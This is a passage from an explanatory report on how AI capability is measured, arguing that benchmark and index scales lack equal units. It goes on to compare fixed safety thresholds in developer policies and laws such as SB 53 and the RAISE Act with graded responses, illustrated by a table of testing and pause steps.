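Lewis (2026) argues in the August essay *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, a problem that better tests wouldn't solve. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but going from 10% to 20% on a benchmark may be a much smaller advance than going from 80% to 90%, or a much larger one. Someone who gets six questions right on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

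How large a capability gain appears depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. The increase of about seven hours is larger than all earlier progress measured in hours, but it is only about 1.3 doublings.

Lewis finds the same weakness in the ECI, which uses an S-shaped curve to turn scores into points. On the usual logistic curve, going from 50% to 88% on a benchmark adds twice as many points as going from 27% to 50%. On the complementary log-log, a lopsided curve also used in statistics, it adds only 1.4 times as many. Several curves may fit the data about equally well, so the relative size of the two gains is partly an assumption. Benchmark designers also aim their questions at current models, which can make progress look steadier than it is.

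This argument mostly doesn't affect rankings. Stretching or squeezing a scale never changes which of two scores is higher, so a fixed limit still works, as does a comparison with an older model that a developer has judged safe. The argument matters more for margins and speed limits. The margins calculated above depend on the next 3.5 points on the index representing the same gain in capability as the last 3.5, and a claim that progress has doubled depends on points gained in 2026 representing the same gain as points gained in 2024.

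A developer can set up an early warning using only the order in which models pass tests and the dates when they pass. Suppose that in three earlier model families, the first model to pass a simple laboratory planning test came nine, six and four months before the first to pass a full simulation. A developer that tests every month and needs two months to prepare safeguards could use the simple test as its alarm, without knowing how many points separate the two tests. The shrinking gaps would also give it a reason to shorten its schedule. For research speed, the time a fixed project takes with and without AI is a better measure than points on an index, because hours, unlike index points, are equal units.

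### Fixed limits and graded responses

Fixed limits have practical advantages that a more flexible rule can lose. People can read the limit before the model exists, outsiders can check which side of it a score falls on, and a company that wants to go ahead has to break or rewrite its commitment in public. Fixed limits are also easier to agree on. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, notes that people with very different expectations about AI can accept such commitments because the commitments apply only if a model reaches a threshold. Someone who thinks a dangerous ability is decades away gives up little by promising to act when it appears. But Open Philanthropy also warns that the evaluations these commitments rely on are not on track to support them.

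Limits that developers set for themselves are easier to change than they seem. Anthropic's August report listed an updated threshold for automated research, and the company said about three months later that it had met a research threshold. An update may well improve a threshold, but readers can rely less on a limit that the developer can change as its model approaches it. GovAI is more sympathetic to the third version of Anthropic's policy, judging that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep.

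More efficient training can also make a fixed limit a worse guide to capability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify frontier models using a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which is clear and easy to check. But according to 机器之心, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and has asked lawmakers since June to lower the threshold to 10^25.

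Graded responses avoid the cliff edge. For the limit of 160 in the earlier example, a developer might adopt these steps:

| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 145 | Test every six months |
| 145 to 152 | Test every three months and give outside evaluators access |
| 152 to 160 | Add safeguards and delay internal use of each new model |
| 160 or more | Stop further training and release until an outside review |

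An error of one point now usually changes the testing schedule or the length of a delay, rather than deciding whether the project stops. Several recent proposals take this approach. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for laws that include speed limits as well as testing and audits. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a policy on the pace of development.

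Under a purely graded system, a developer could take one reasonable step after another without ever having to stop, and it could dispute each new boundary. The last row of the table is therefore the most important, and should work like a traditional fixed limit, with a named test, a set number of runs and a margin chosen in advance. The developer can adjust the earlier rows as it learns more about its tests, but someone else should have to approve any change to the last row.
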